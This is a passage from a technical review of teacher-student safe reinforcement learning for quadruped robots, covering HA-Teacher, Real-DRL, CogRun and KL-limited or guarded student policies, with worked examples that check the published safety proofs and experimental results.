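The safety set has no limit on tilt, unlike Yang and colleagues' trigger set, so a Go2 that started to roll over at a normal speed and height would not trigger a takeover under these settings. The teacher corrects orientation errors once it has control, though.

### How the teacher computes a recovery

Cai and colleagues require a safe teacher to keep the robot in the safety set throughout the takeover, keep its own commands within physical limits, and have the robot back in the self-learning region when the takeover ends. To meet these requirements, the teacher computes a new controller each time it takes over.

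It first chooses a goal between the robot's current state and the desired one:

e* = χ·e(k)

Here e(k) is the tracking error when the takeover begins, and χ is 0.15. A robot moving at 0.70 m/s has a speed error of 0.30 m/s, so the goal is an error of 0.045 m/s, or a speed of 0.445 m/s. The teacher then predicts the robot's motion relative to that goal with a linear model:

ê(t+1) = A·ê(t) + B·a(t) + h(ê(t))

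In this equation, ê = e − e* is the remaining distance to the goal, and a contains six commanded accelerations, three linear and three angular. A and B describe the motion of a single rigid body. Height changes with vertical speed, orientation changes with turning rate, and the velocities change with the commanded accelerations. h is the model mismatch, which covers everything A and B leave out.

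The only part of the model that changes from one takeover to the next is a rotation matrix, which depends on the orientation of the robot's body. This limits how far the model can adapt to the environment, though Cai and colleagues describe it as adapting in real time. Friction and the shape of the ground do not appear in A or B, so if ice stops the feet from producing the commanded braking force, the whole difference becomes part of h.

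The teacher's action is a linear function of the distance to the goal, a = F·ê. To find a suitable matrix F, a solver searches for matrices Q, R and T that satisfy a set of linear matrix inequalities. These are conditions of the form M ≻ 0, meaning that the matrix M is positive definite, the matrix equivalent of a positive number. The solution gives F = R·Q⁻¹ and P = Q⁻¹. The proof applies inside the ellipsoid êᵀPê ≤ 1 around the goal.

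| Inequality | What it secures |
|---|---|
| I − C̄QC̄ᵀ ≻ 0 | The ellipsoid stays within a patch around the goal |
| [Q, Rᵀ; R, T] ≻ 0 and I − D̄TD̄ᵀ ≻ 0 | The teacher's commands stay within the acceleration limits |
| Q − n·diag²(s(k)) ≻ 0 | The takeover starts inside the ellipsoid |
| [(α − (1 + 1/γ)κ)Q, (AQ + BR)ᵀ; AQ + BR, Q/(1 + γ)] ≻ 0 | The robot moves closer to the goal at every step, despite some model mismatch |

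Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix. C̄ and D̄ are scaled versions of the matrices that select the limited errors and accelerations, and n is the number of state variables.

The patch is a smaller copy of the safety set, centred on the goal, with limits θ times those of the safety set. It fits inside the safety set if θ + χη < 1, so with χ = 0.15 and η = 0.7, θ must be below 0.895. The patch must also be large enough to include the point where the takeover starts. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), which describes a later version of the system, gives this condition as θ + χη > η, so θ must be above 0.595 here.

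The final inequality in the table does the most work. If V = êᵀPê is the squared distance to the goal, the inequality guarantees that

V(t+1) ≤ α·V(t)

With α = 0.8, the squared distance falls by at least 20% per step, so the distance falls by at least about 11%. A robot that starts inside the ellipsoid therefore cannot leave it during the takeover.

The constants κ and γ reserve part of this progress for errors in the model. The proof splits the next value of V into two parts:

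V(t+1) ≤ (1 + γ)·(value that the model predicts) + (1 + 1/γ)·(contribution of the mismatch)

The mismatch can contribute at most κ·V(t) to the second part. Cai and colleagues set κ to 0.01. If γ were 0.1, the second part would be at most 11 × 0.01 = 0.11 times V(t). That would leave 0.8 − 0.11 = 0.69 times V(t) for the first part, so the model would have to predict that V drops to 0.69/1.1, or about 63%, of its current value. The controller therefore has to aim for a larger decrease in V than the proof guarantees.

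### Where the proof may not apply

The published inequalities do not seem to fit the experiment's settings. The state has ten variables, so n = 10. When excessive speed triggers a takeover, the speed error is at least 0.28 m/s. If s(k) stands for the tracking error, the third row of the table requires the ellipsoid to extend at least √10 × 0.28 = 0.89 m/s from the goal along the speed axis. The first row limits this distance to at most 0.895 × 0.4 = 0.36 m/s, so the two conditions cannot both hold. The same conflict arises when height triggers the takeover, with corresponding figures of 0.33 m and 0.13 m.

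This probably reflects an overly strict third condition rather than a flaw in the whole approach. The robot starts only about 0.24 m/s from the teacher's goal, so an ellipsoid that reaches 0.36 m/s could include its starting state. The software may use a looser condition, in which case the published theorem does not exactly describe the controller in the experiments.

The proof also assumes that the mismatch changes gradually as the robot moves. For any two states in the patch, the mismatches can differ by at most √κ times the distance between the states, where P defines the distance. With κ = 0.01, the limit is one-tenth of the distance. But contact with the ground often changes abruptly, because a foot may grip in one state and slip in another that is almost identical. Cai and colleagues choose the value of κ and do not report measuring the mismatch on their simulated terrain.

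A constant force, such as a steady sideways push, has the same effect in every state, so it satisfies the assumption even with κ = 0. But it can still stop the robot from reaching the teacher's goal. The claimed 20% reduction at every step holds only if the mismatch is zero at the goal, which the stated assumption does not guarantee.

The time needed to solve the inequalities could matter too. Cao and colleagues report 0.01 to 0.04 seconds for their version and consider this negligible. At fifty decisions a second, however, that is half to two control steps, during which a stumbling robot keeps moving. Cao and colleagues also assume that the sensors, computing hardware and mechanical parts work correctly.

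### How long a takeover must last

Because the student regains control after a fixed number of steps, the teacher needs enough time to return the robot to the self-learning region. Cai and colleagues give a minimum:

τ_min = [ ln(1 − (1 + ε)χ²) − 2·ln(1 + 1/ε) − ln(1 + χ) ] / ln α

The constant ε comes from the proof and can be any positive number for which the first logarithm exists. Cai and colleagues do not give the value they used. With ε = 10, χ = 0.15 and α = 0.8, the calculation is:

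τ_min = (−0.284 − 0.191 − 0.140) / (−0.223) ≈ 2.8 steps

The takeover therefore has to last at least three steps. This minimum is less useful if ε is chosen poorly. For the same robot and controller, ε = 1 raises it to about 7.1 steps. Cai and colleagues use ten steps, which is enough in either case.

The additional steps give the student more room before another takeover. As a simplified example, suppose speed is the only error and the distance to the goal shrinks at exactly the rate in the proof. A robot that starts at 0.70 m/s slows to 0.67 m/s after one step, 0.63 m/s after three and 0.53 m/s after ten. After one step it is back in the self-learning region, but so close to the edge that the student could easily cause another takeover. After ten steps it is much further from the edge.

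A longer takeover gives the student less practice. Cao and colleagues warn that a very short one can have the same effect, because the robot may not get far enough inside the region and the teacher ends up dominating. Unlike Yang and colleagues' hand-back test, the fixed horizon does not account for what the student is about to do. If the student's policy still accelerates the robot, the robot will keep leaving the region until that policy changes.

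### What the student learns from the teacher's steps

Theinputs to the teacher and the student both include the tracking error. The student also receives the distance to the next waypoint and the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the waypoint, so it can learn to reach waypoints efficiently. The teacher can only correct errors in the robot's motion.

The student earns reward for reducing tracking error, approaching a waypoint and arriving quickly, and loses reward for collisions and energy use. A smaller reward term encourages it to follow the planner's speed and direction commands.

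During a takeover, the replay buffer stores the student's observation, the teacher's action, the next observation and the task reward. The student's learning algorithm samples these transitions in the same way as the student's own. The critic learns how much reward followed the teacher's action. There is no imitation loss, so the student shifts towards similar actions only if the critic rates them more highly than the alternatives.

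The student therefore learns to prefer some of the teacher's actions, but the teacher's guarantee does not apply to it. The proof covers a particular linear controller, which the solver recomputes for each takeover. The student is a neural network with different inputs, and it may respond differently in a state only slightly different from those in its training data. If the task reward favours a risky action, the student may prefer that action even though the teacher would never choose it.

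The buffer also contains very few examples of the student acting in the gap, because the teacher normally selects every action from when the robot enters the gap until it has returned. The buffer does contain many successful recoveries by the teacher, so the critic has to estimate the value of the student's own actions from the teacher's actions. If the estimate is too high, the takeovers prevent the failures that would correct it.

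Cai and colleagues do not describe a penalty for needing the teacher, so the student could learn to rely on the teacher taking over, as in the earlier shortcut example. The reward for reducing the tracking error provides some protection, because the student loses reward as it approaches the edge of the region. However, the student may still move toward the edge if doing so brings it to a waypoint sooner.

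Uniform sampling creates another problem as the student improves and the teacher takes over less often. If the robot needs one ten-step takeover in every thousand steps, only 1% of the new data comes from the teacher. The student then gets little practice with the situations where mistakes are most dangerous. Mao and colleagues later stored the teacher's and student's transitions in separate replay buffers and tested the system on a real quadruped.

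### Results on simulated rough terrain

Cai and colleagues ran their experiments in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator from Nvidia. The course had uneven ground, movable stones, trees and large rocks, with four waypoints before the destination. They compared their system with the teacher alone and with two students trained without a teacher. One student used Phy-DRL, and the other used CLF-DRL, whose reward is derived from a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that a good controller should steadily reduce.

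| Controller | Training episodes | Outcome | Waypoints | Travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | 1,500 | Fell and collided | 0 | – | – |
| CLF-DRL | 3,000 | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| CLF-DRL | 4,500 | Fell | 1 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | 1,500 | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | 3,000 | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | 4,500 | No fall or collision | 4 | 56.6 s | 27,722 J |
| Student with teacher | 1,500 | Collided | 2 | – | – |
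| Student with teacher | 3,000 | Succeeded | 4 | 48.6 s | 23,763 J |
| Student with teacher | 4,500 | Succeeded | 4 | 45.4 s | 22,278 J |
| Teacher alone | None | Succeeded | 4 | 59.3 s | 29,271 J |

After 4,500 episodes, the student with a teacher covered the course in 23% less time than the teacher alone and used 24% less energy. Almost all of the energy saving came from finishing sooner, because average power fell by less than 1%, from 494 to 491 watts.

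The comparison with Phy-DRL is less clear because Cai and colleagues mark its final run as unsuccessful but also list four waypoints, a travel time and no fall or collision. If the robot did finish, Phy-DRL was slightly faster than the teacher alone, even though it had trained without a teacher. The student with a teacher would still be 20% faster than Phy-DRL. It also completed the course after 3,000 episodes, when Phy-DRL was still colliding with obstacles.

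The student's collision at 1,500 episodes shows that the safety guarantee does not cover obstacles. The safety set limits speed and height, so the teacher will not take over if the robot walks into a tree at 0.4 m/s with its body at the right height. Avoiding obstacles depends on the planner choosing a clear route and the student following it. The teacher alone completed the course without a collision, so the planner's route was usable. The early student probably did not follow it closely enough.

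Cai and colleagues note that a safety set could include limits on the robot's heading to help prevent collisions. The teacher would then respond when the robot turned away from its route, but the student would have less freedom to find a better way around an obstacle.

The results give only one value for each controller at each stage of training and don't show how much performance varies between repeated runs. Large differences, such as that between finishing the course and falling before the first waypoint, are less likely to be due to chance than the three-second improvement between 3,000 and 4,500 episodes. But one run on one course cannot establish a failure rate. Cai and colleagues do report that the robot stayed within the safety set throughout training, which the teacher was designed to ensure.

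It is also unclear how much of the final performance comes from the student, because Cai and colleagues do not report how often the teacher acted during the successful runs or how the student performed without it. The times and energy figures are therefore best read as results for the combined system.

### Performance lost to a narrow self-learning region

The teacher protects the robot by keeping the student close to the target speed, which limits how much the student can improve. The student can act alone only between 0.12 and 0.68 m/s. If the robot has a more efficient gait at 0.75 m/s, the student cannot use it for more than a moment, because the teacher will take over and slow the robot to well below that speed, even though 0.75 m/s is inside the safety set.

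The student's critic also has no reliable way to learn that such a gait would be better. Its data from above 0.68 m/s come mostly from the teacher slowing the robot down and include no examples of the robot settling into a faster gait.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could slow the robot. If the teacher, working alone, kept to the target speed of 0.4 m/s, its 59.3-second journey covered about 24 metres. The trained student would then have averaged 0.52 m/s over the same distance. A student that held 0.68 m/s throughout, the fastest it could go without repeatedly triggering the teacher, would take 35 seconds. The real minimum time would be longer, because a robot has to slow down for turns and obstacles.

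The loss grows when several quantities have limits. With η = 0.7, the student can use 70% of the permitted speed range and 70% of the permitted height range, which is only 49% of the combinations the engineer has declared safe. A gait that needs the robot to crouch while moving fast is especially likely to fall outside this smaller region.

Raising η would give the student more freedom but leave the teacher a smaller margin. With η = 0.9, the student could act alone between 0.04 and 0.76 m/s, but the gap below the upper safety limit would shrink from 0.12 to 0.04 m/s. The range of patch sizes that satisfies the two conditions on θ would also narrow from 0.3 to 0.1. A delay or sudden slip would then be more likely to carry the robot out of the safety set before the teacher could respond.

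Cai and colleagues do not test other values of η, so their results do not show how much the narrow region reduces performance in practice. The sharp drop in reward when Yang and colleagues tightened their trigger set suggests that the reduction can be large. An engineer who wants a faster robot could instead raise the target speed, which would move the whole region upwards. But this means choosing in advance the range where the best gait lies, which the student was supposed to discover.

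## Real-DRL: learning on a physical quadruped under a model-based teacher

Real-DRL keeps the basic design of the HA-Teacher system. The student acts alone inside the self-learning region, and when the robot leaves that region, a teacher computed from the equations of motion brings it back. Mao and colleagues call the two parts DRL-Student and PHY-Teacher. They changed how the student samples its experience and the safety proof's assumptions about errors in the robot model, and they tested the system on a real Unitree A1.

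Real-DRL also changes how a takeover ends. The teacher keeps control until the robot is back inside the region, rather than for a fixed number of steps. The drawback is that the student resumes control at the region's edge, where one bad step triggers another takeover.

### Batches that depend on the robot's state

Real-DRL stores the student's and the teacher's steps in separate buffers, so that recoveries do not become scarce in training as takeovers become rare. Before each update of the networks, it calculates how many transitions to draw from each:

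teacher samples = min{ L, ⌈L·(ρ₁σ + ρ₂)⌉ }

student samples = L − teacher samples

L is the batch size, the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are constants the engineer chooses. The safety status, σ, is a squared distance from the desired state. It equals 1 at the edge of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safety set.

Mao and colleagues illustrate the rule with L = 5, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0. If the safety status is 0.4, then 5 × 0.4 = 2, so the batch contains two teacher samples and three student samples. All five samples come from the student at the desired state and from the teacher at the edge of the ellipsoid, so the student trains on recoveries when the robot may need one.

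The constant ρ₂ sets the minimum share of teacher transitions in each batch. If the teacher produced 1% of the stored data, uniform sampling would put about five of its transitions in a batch of 512. With ρ₂ = 0.05, the batch contains at least 26. Early in training, when the teacher has taken over only once, for ten steps, the batch has to repeat some of those ten transitions to reach 26, and the critic may overfit to that one recovery.

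The settings in the experiments behave very differently from the illustration.

| Experiment | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Teacher samples at the desired state | Teacher samples at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadruped | 0.01 | 0.05 | 26 of 512 | 31 of 512 |
| Cart-pole | 10 | 0.1 | 52 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

On the simulated quadruped, the mixture hardly depends on the robot's state. On the cart-pole, every sample comes from the teacher once σ reaches 0.09, only 30% of the way to the edge. Neither experiment tests the gradual change that the illustration suggests.

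### A limit on the size of the model's error

HA-Teacher's proof relies on a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the model mismatch can change from one state to another. Real-DRL limits the size of the mismatch instead:

hᵀPh ≤ κ

Here h is the mismatch, and P is the matrix that defines the teacher's ellipsoid around its temporary goal. With κ = 0.01, the mismatch can shift the robot's state in one step by at most a tenth of the distance from the goal to the edge of the ellipsoid. Within that limit the mismatch may change abruptly, so a foot can grip in one state and slip in the next. A steady push also satisfies the assumption if it is weak enough. Abrupt changes and steady pushes are common for a walking robot, and both caused problems for the earlier proof.

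The weaker assumption leads to a weaker result. If V is the squared distance to the teacher's goal, the proof now gives:

V(t+1) < α·V(t) + (1 + 1/φ)·κ

The constant φ plays the same part as γ in HA-Teacher's proof. For the real robot, α = 0.9, φ = 0.15 and κ = 0.01, so the added term is 0.077. V shrinks while it is large, but it may settle at 0.077/0.1 = 0.77, which is 88% of the distance to the edge. The proof therefore doesn't show that the robot reaches the goal. It shows that the robot gets close enough to re-enter the self-learning region at some point, without saying how many steps this takes, and only if the settings meet two conditions:

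η < θ + χη < 1

(1 + 1/φ)·κ/(1 − α) < (1 − χ)²η²/θ²

As before, η sets the size of the self-learning region, θ the size of the patch around the teacher's goal, and χ the position of that goal. The first condition ensures that the takeover starts inside the patch and that the patch lies inside the safety set. The second ensures that the robot settles inside the self-learning region.

The published settings for the real robot do not meet both conditions. Mao and colleagues set χ and θ to 0.3, but give η as 0.6 in one place and 0.3 in another. With η = 0.6, θ + χη is 0.48, so takeovers begin outside the patch. With η = 0.3, the first condition holds, but the second requires 0.77 to be less than 0.49. The simulated quadruped's settings also fail the first condition, while the cart-pole's meet both. All three experiments also inherit the overly strict starting condition from HA-Teacher's inequalities.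 The controllers may work well anyway, but the theorem does not cover the quadruped experiments as the paper describes them.

### Compensating for a large error

Mao and colleagues accept that unfamiliar ground may break the limit on mismatch, so they add a check at every step of a takeover. The teacher uses its model to predict the current state from the previous state and action. The difference between the measured and predicted states is an estimate of the mismatch. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the teacher adds a correction to its action:

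a_correction ≈ (BᵀB + λI)⁻¹Bᵀ(measured state − predicted state)

B describes the effect of the commanded accelerations, and λ is a tiny constant that makes the inverse exist.

Suppose the model predicts a speed of 0.50 m/s, but the robot is on a slope and reaches 0.56 m/s. The controller runs 30 times a second, so it would have to slow the robot at 1.8 m/s² to cancel the 0.06 m/s error in one step. The printed formula instead gives a forward acceleration of 1.8 m/s², which would double the error. This is probably a sign error in the paper, because a controller that amplified every large disturbance would be unlikely to keep a robot upright.

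Even with the sign reversed, the correction arrives one step late when a foot suddenly slips, because it responds to the error in the previous step. On ice, a larger command may not produce more force. The proof shows only that the teacher's original action stays within the acceleration limits, and the correction could push the total beyond them.

No experiment tests the correction on its own. The closest is a simulation on ground covered with stones, which compares a teacher that updates its model at each takeover with one that keeps its model fixed. In a video, the teacher with the fixed model fails to keep the robot safe, while the teacher that updates its model succeeds, even when the robot is kicked. This supports updating the model, but not the correction.

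Computing a new controller also takes time. Mao and colleagues wrote a solver in C that takes 36 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a robot to carry, compared with 138 milliseconds for their earlier Python software. Even the C solver takes slightly longer than a control step, which lasts 33 milliseconds. The real-robot experiment ran the Python software on a desktop computer. On similar hardware, that software takes about 49 milliseconds.

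### The hardware test

The hardware test closely matches Cao and colleagues' test of their Runtime Learning Machine. In both, the student trained in simulation at 0.6 m/s, then walked indoors on a real A1 at 0.35 m/s in 15-second episodes. Real-DRL also calls its system "the runtime learning machine" when describing the learning settings, so the two papers may share an experiment, and counting them as independent confirmation would be unwise.

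The safety set allowed the robot's speed to differ from its target by up to 0.6 m/s and its body height by up to 0.12 m. With a target speed of 0.35 m/s, the robot could stand still or walk slowly backwards and stay within the allowed speed range. The set had no limit on tilt.

Mao and colleagues compared three systems: a Phy-DRL policy transferred directly from simulation, as in the earlier test; the same policy with further training on the robot but no teacher; and Real-DRL. The second is a useful control because it shows what practice alone can achieve. Mao and colleagues conclude that Phy-DRL could not guarantee the robot's safety, while Real-DRL always did.

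They also switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20, and report, as Cao and colleagues did, that the student had learned to be safe by episode 20. With the full system running, they then disturbed the robot in three ways:

- random errors in the student's commands, plus sudden drops of a payload of about 1.8 kg onto the robot's back
- random errors, a kick and a fault that interrupted the robot's computing or communication
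- random errors and a sudden push from the side.

The random errors affected only the student's commands, so they had no effect once the teacher took over. The kicks, pushes and payloads are harder tests of the teacher because they act on the robot whichever of the two is in control.

| Hardware test | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Real-DRL against the two Phy-DRL systems | Phase plot of body height and forward speed, and a video |
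| Teacher off in episodes 1 and 20 | Video |
| Three combinations of disturbances | Video |

A phase plot shows two quantities against each other, so a reader can see whether the robot crossed a limit in that run. The paper reports no counts of falls, limit violations or takeovers on the real robot. The evidence therefore shows that the system can keep a real quadruped upright under rough treatment, but not how reliably.

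### Simulated rough ground with ice

A simulated Unitree Go2 learned from scratch on a course that went from flat to uneven ground, with obstacles and patches of ice. After 4,500 episodes, Mao and colleagues compared the full system with five alternatives. Two of these, neural Simplex and runtime assurance, also have a backup controller.

| Controller | Outcome | Waypoints | Travel time | Energy |
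|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | Collided | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Succeeded | 4 | 55.5 s | 26,818 J |
| Real-DRL | Succeeded | 4 | 45.3 s | 21,742 J |

Real-DRL took 18% less time than its teacher alone, which accounts for almost all of its 19% energy saving. Mao and colleagues attribute the failures of the other backup systems to their fixed models of the robot. That is plausible for the fall, but the collision may have had more to do with route-following. The table lists one outcome per controller and doesn't separate the student's contribution from the teacher's.

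The student could also depart further from the planned speed before the teacher took over, with the limit rising from 0.28 m/s in the HA-Teacher study to 0.9 m/s here. Yet the final travel times were almost identical, at 45.4 and 45.3 seconds. This suggests that the narrow self-learning region was not the main thing that limited the earlier student, though the evidence is weak because the courses differed.

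The wider limits may be too loose to detect some falls. They allow the body height to differ from its target by up to 0.6 m, so if the target was 0.3 m, as in the HA-Teacher study, a robot lying flat on the ground would still be within the height limit. Unlike the hardware test, this test limited pitch to within 1 radian (57 degrees) of its target, so a robot tipping far forwards or backwards would trigger a takeover.

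### Testing the parts on a cart-pole

Mao and colleagues used a simulated cart with a pole to test individual parts of the system. The cart had to stay within 1 m of the centre and the pole within 1 radian of upright.

Mao and colleagues tested the sampling rule on a track with two surfaces. The common surface, which resembled the student's earlier training environment, made up 90% of its new experience, and the rare surface made up 10%. Their slides for the paper give the friction coefficients as 40 and 10. One student used the two buffers and the sampling rule, while another drew uniformly from a single buffer with the same total capacity. After both finished learning, the researchers switched the teacher off and started each student from five random states. Both students were safe on the common surface, but only the one with two buffers was safe on the rare surface.

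This is the clearest evidence that extra practice with the teacher's recoveries produces a safer student. It doesn't show that the mixture has to depend on the robot's state, because the comparison changed the buffers and the sampling rule together. A fixed mixture, such as half from each buffer, might have worked just as well.

In another test, the researchers removed the teacher's transitions from the student's training data. Students trained with these transitions learned faster and more steadily and earned higher rewards than those trained without them, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' earlier cart-pole result.

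The teacher's share of the steps in each episode fell over 100 episodes, and the teacher rarely acted after episode 50. With the teacher off, the student kept the cart and pole within their limits by episode 5 and held them much closer to the target by episode 50 (the slides give episode 20 for the second result). Mao and colleagues describe this as learning safety first and performance second. The order may depend on the task. On a cart-pole, staying near the target is both the safe behaviour and the goal, so safety and performance do not compete as they can for a robot rewarded for speed.

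### What an unassisted episode can establish

Switching the teacher off is the most direct way to find out whether the student can act safely by itself. One good episode shows that the student can succeed alone, but it is weak evidence of how often the student would fail. A student that falls in half of its episodes has an even chance of passing a one-episode test. Five successes in a row are better evidence, but a student that fails in 45% of episodes would still manage that about once in twenty attempts.

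To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, an engineer would need about 300 successful episodes in a row. At 15 seconds each, that is 75 minutes of walking, which is feasible on a real quadruped. The student would have to stop learning during the test so that every episode uses the same policy.

Much of this evidence can be collected with the teacher still on. The student completes an episode unaided if the teacher never acts, and might have failed without the teacher otherwise. For a fixed student, the share of episodes with at least one takeover is therefore an upper estimate of how often the student would leave the safety set without the teacher. Mao and colleagues instead report the share of steps on which the teacher acts, which cannot replace this figure. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a share of 1% could mean ten teacher steps in every episode or one long takeover in a single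 episode out of many.

Comparing episodes 1 and 20 on the real robot also doesn't show what caused the improvement. The student had practised for 300 seconds and had received the teacher's data, and either could explain the change. The cart-pole experiments separate these two factors, but the hardware test does not. The researchers also didn't report kicking or pushing the A1 with the teacher off, so the student's own ability to recover from a disturbance is unknown.

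### CogRun, a successor tested in a forest

Cai and Mao, who worked on both HA-Teacher and Real-DRL, later developed a successor called CogRun with the psychologist Christian Lebiere. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) describe it in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*. CogRun learns entirely on a Jetson computer on the robot, so it needs no wireless link. The teacher, called the Rational-Agent, runs 200 times a second on the computer's main processor, while the student, called the Learning-Agent, acts 20 times a second on the graphics processor.

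The safety set now includes obstacles. The robot has to stay at least 1.2 m from them and keep its body height between 0.15 m and 0.45 m. For navigation, the teacher is a route planner called Interactive-FAR. In a harder task, where the student turns camera data directly into acceleration commands, the teacher combines that planner with Real-DRL's physics-based controller. Unlike Real-DRL's published reward, the reward here also penalizes the student for every step the teacher controls.

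CogRun removes the gap between the self-learning region and the safety limits, so the teacher takes over only after the robot has left the safety set. This is reasonable for obstacles, because a robot 1.2 m from a tree still has room to stop. It is riskier for body height, because the robot has already sunk to half its normal height when the teacher takes over. Without the gap, the robot can also break the formal safety limits even if it never falls or collides.

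To compensate, the student's action changes gradually as the robot approaches the limits:

a = (1 − w)·a_network + w·a_memory

The weight w is the safety status from Real-DRL's sampling rule, capped at 1. The second action, a_memory, is a weighted average of teacher actions from the replay buffer. If the network commands 1 m/s, the remembered actions average 0.2 m/s, and w is 0.4, the robot receives a command of 0.68 m/s. The teacher's experience can therefore slow the robot before the network has learned to slow down. But if the teacher once steered left around a tree and once right, the average may steer the robot straight at it.

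CogRun chooses which stored transitions to replay by adding scores for similarity to the present situation, frequency and recency, an idea that Cai and colleagues take from research on human memory. Real-DRL's rule sets how many samples come from the teacher, but not which ones. The similarity score cannot exceed 1, whereas the frequency and recency score has no such limit:

score = ln( Σ Δ⁻ᵝ )

The sum covers every transition in the same group, Δ is the number of steps since each one occurred, and β sets how quickly a transition's contribution shrinks with age. With β = 0.5, a group with one transition at each of the last 1,000 steps scores about 4.1, while a group with a single transition from ten steps ago scores about −1.2. Similarity cannot make up that difference, so each buffer may undersample rare experiences, which Real-DRL's sampling rule was meant to prevent. CogRun's separate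 teacher buffer still guarantees that each batch contains some recoveries.

Cai and colleagues tested the harder task on a forest path with loose stones and packed dirt. They compared CogRun with Real-DRL, the Runtime Learning Machine and model predictive shielding, which also switches to a backup controller. Each system ran for 20 consecutive learning episodes. A dead zone is a place the robot can enter but cannot safely cross, such as a hole hidden by leaves.

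| System | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The paper prints the last figure as 118, but the listed failures leave 11.

A robot running Real-DRL fell or collided in nine of 20 episodes with the teacher available, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of assured safety. Loose stones could easily push model mismatch past its limit, and limits on speed and height do not directly prevent a robot from tipping over. The safety sets published for Real-DRL's own quadruped experiments do not cover obstacles. The forest results suggest that these gaps matter once a robot leaves the laboratory.

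The difference between no such failures and nine is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, 20 episodes without a fall or collision are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Cai and colleagues also say little about how they set up the other systems. If Real-DRL ran without the route planner, for example, that could explain why Real-DRL collided and CogRun did not.

CogRun's teacher included Real-DRL's physics-based controller, so a better balance controller is probably not the reason for the improvement. The new replay method, the blended actions, the planner and the takeover penalty may each have contributed. Cai and colleagues tested the first two separately only on a simulated three-wheeled vehicle, with five training runs of 60 episodes for each version. The new replay method earned more reward than random sampling, and blending raised the reward further. They do not report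 falls or collisions for these versions, or any test on the quadruped with the teacher switched off.

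## Students that must outperform a flawed teacher

The model-based teachers in the last two sections take over when the robot leaves a region of safe states. Inside that region the student can take any action, which helps explain how the simulated Go2 student finished its course faster than its teacher. Other schemes compare the student with the teacher directly, measuring how far their actions differ or how much worse the outcome would be by the teacher's estimate. The choice between these approaches matters most when the teacher is slow or not very good, because a student that has to stay close to such a teacher will perform about as poorly. Most of the evidence comes from grid puzzles and simulated driving, so it bears only indirectly on legged robots.

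### A limit on distance from the teacher

Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, train a student to earn as much as it can without straying too far from its teacher:

maximise J(π_s) subject to D(π_t ‖ π_s) ≤ δ

Here π_s is the student's policy, π_t is the teacher's, and δ is the limit. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In a single state it is:

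D = Σ π_t(a) · ln( π_t(a) / π_s(a) )

The sum covers every possible action. D is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows without limit as the student's probability of taking an action that the teacher sometimes takes approaches zero. In their experiments, Nazari and colleagues average D over the states the student visits. A Lagrange multiplier sets the size of the penalty for departing from the teacher.

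Suppose a quadruped's teacher takes a short stride 90% of the time and a long stride 10% of the time, and long strides always get a higher reward. The best student takes long strides as often as the limit allows.

| Limit δ | Share of long strides |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 3.8 | 99% |

The student learns the teacher's slowness along with its caution when the limit on its deviation from the teacher is tight. If the limit is loose enough, the multiplier falls to zero and the teacher has no effect on the final policy.

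The example also has a side effect. With δ = 0.1, the student picks between the two strides at random, which could be less stable on a real robot than using either stride consistently. Nazari and colleagues often got random policies like this. They limited randomness and capped the largest divergence penalties so that the student could disagree completely with the teacher in a small share of states.

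All tests of the method used grids. In one, the teacher's confidence in its advice was about 98% in every square, but its route zigzagged to a target that the student could reach in a straight line. With the cap at the 95th percentile of penalties, the student followed two of the detours and then went straight. At the 90th percentile it never settled on a single route, at the 80th or 85th it followed one detour, and at the 70th or 75th it followed none. In another test, the student could leap over some walls that the teacher always walked around. Without a limit, the student's best route had a divergence of about 0.89. A limit of 0.3 produced a compromise with a divergence of about 0.23.

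Limiting divergence from the teacher does not ensure safety, because the limit treats harmless and dangerous departures alike. A quadruped could stay within its average limit and still depart from the teacher in the one state where a long stride topples it. Capping the penalties makes this worse, since the states where the student may ignore the teacher could be the dangerous ones. Nazari and colleagues distinguish their problem from safe reinforcement learning, and their main aim is to make new policies acceptable to people who already trust an old one.

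### Taking over when the actions differ

Letting the teacher take over protects the robot during training, but the rule that triggers a takeover can hold the student back. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slower one. The student tries to overtake, but its cautious teacher would keep following. If the teacher takes over whenever their actions differ, the car never overtakes and the student never learns whether overtaking works.

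In their version of this rule, the teacher takes over in state s if

E[ ln π_s(a|s) ] < ε, with a drawn from π_t

In other words, the teacher acts when the student is too unlikely to choose what the teacher would choose. Xue and colleagues then limit the return of the behaviour policy, π_b, the mixture of teacher and student:

J(π_t) − G ≤ J(π_b) ≤ J(π_t) + G

G = √2 · (1 − β) · R_max · √(H − ε) / (1 − γ)²

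The paper's main text prints J(π_t) in the middle by mistake, but its appendix has J(π_b).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J(π_t), J(π_b) | Expected returns of the teacher and of the mixture |
| R_max | Largest possible reward for one step |
| β | Takeover rate, from 0 to 1, giving more weight to states where the policies differ more |
| H | Average entropy of the teacher's policy, a measure of how random its actions are |
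| ε | Takeover threshold |
| γ | Discount factor |

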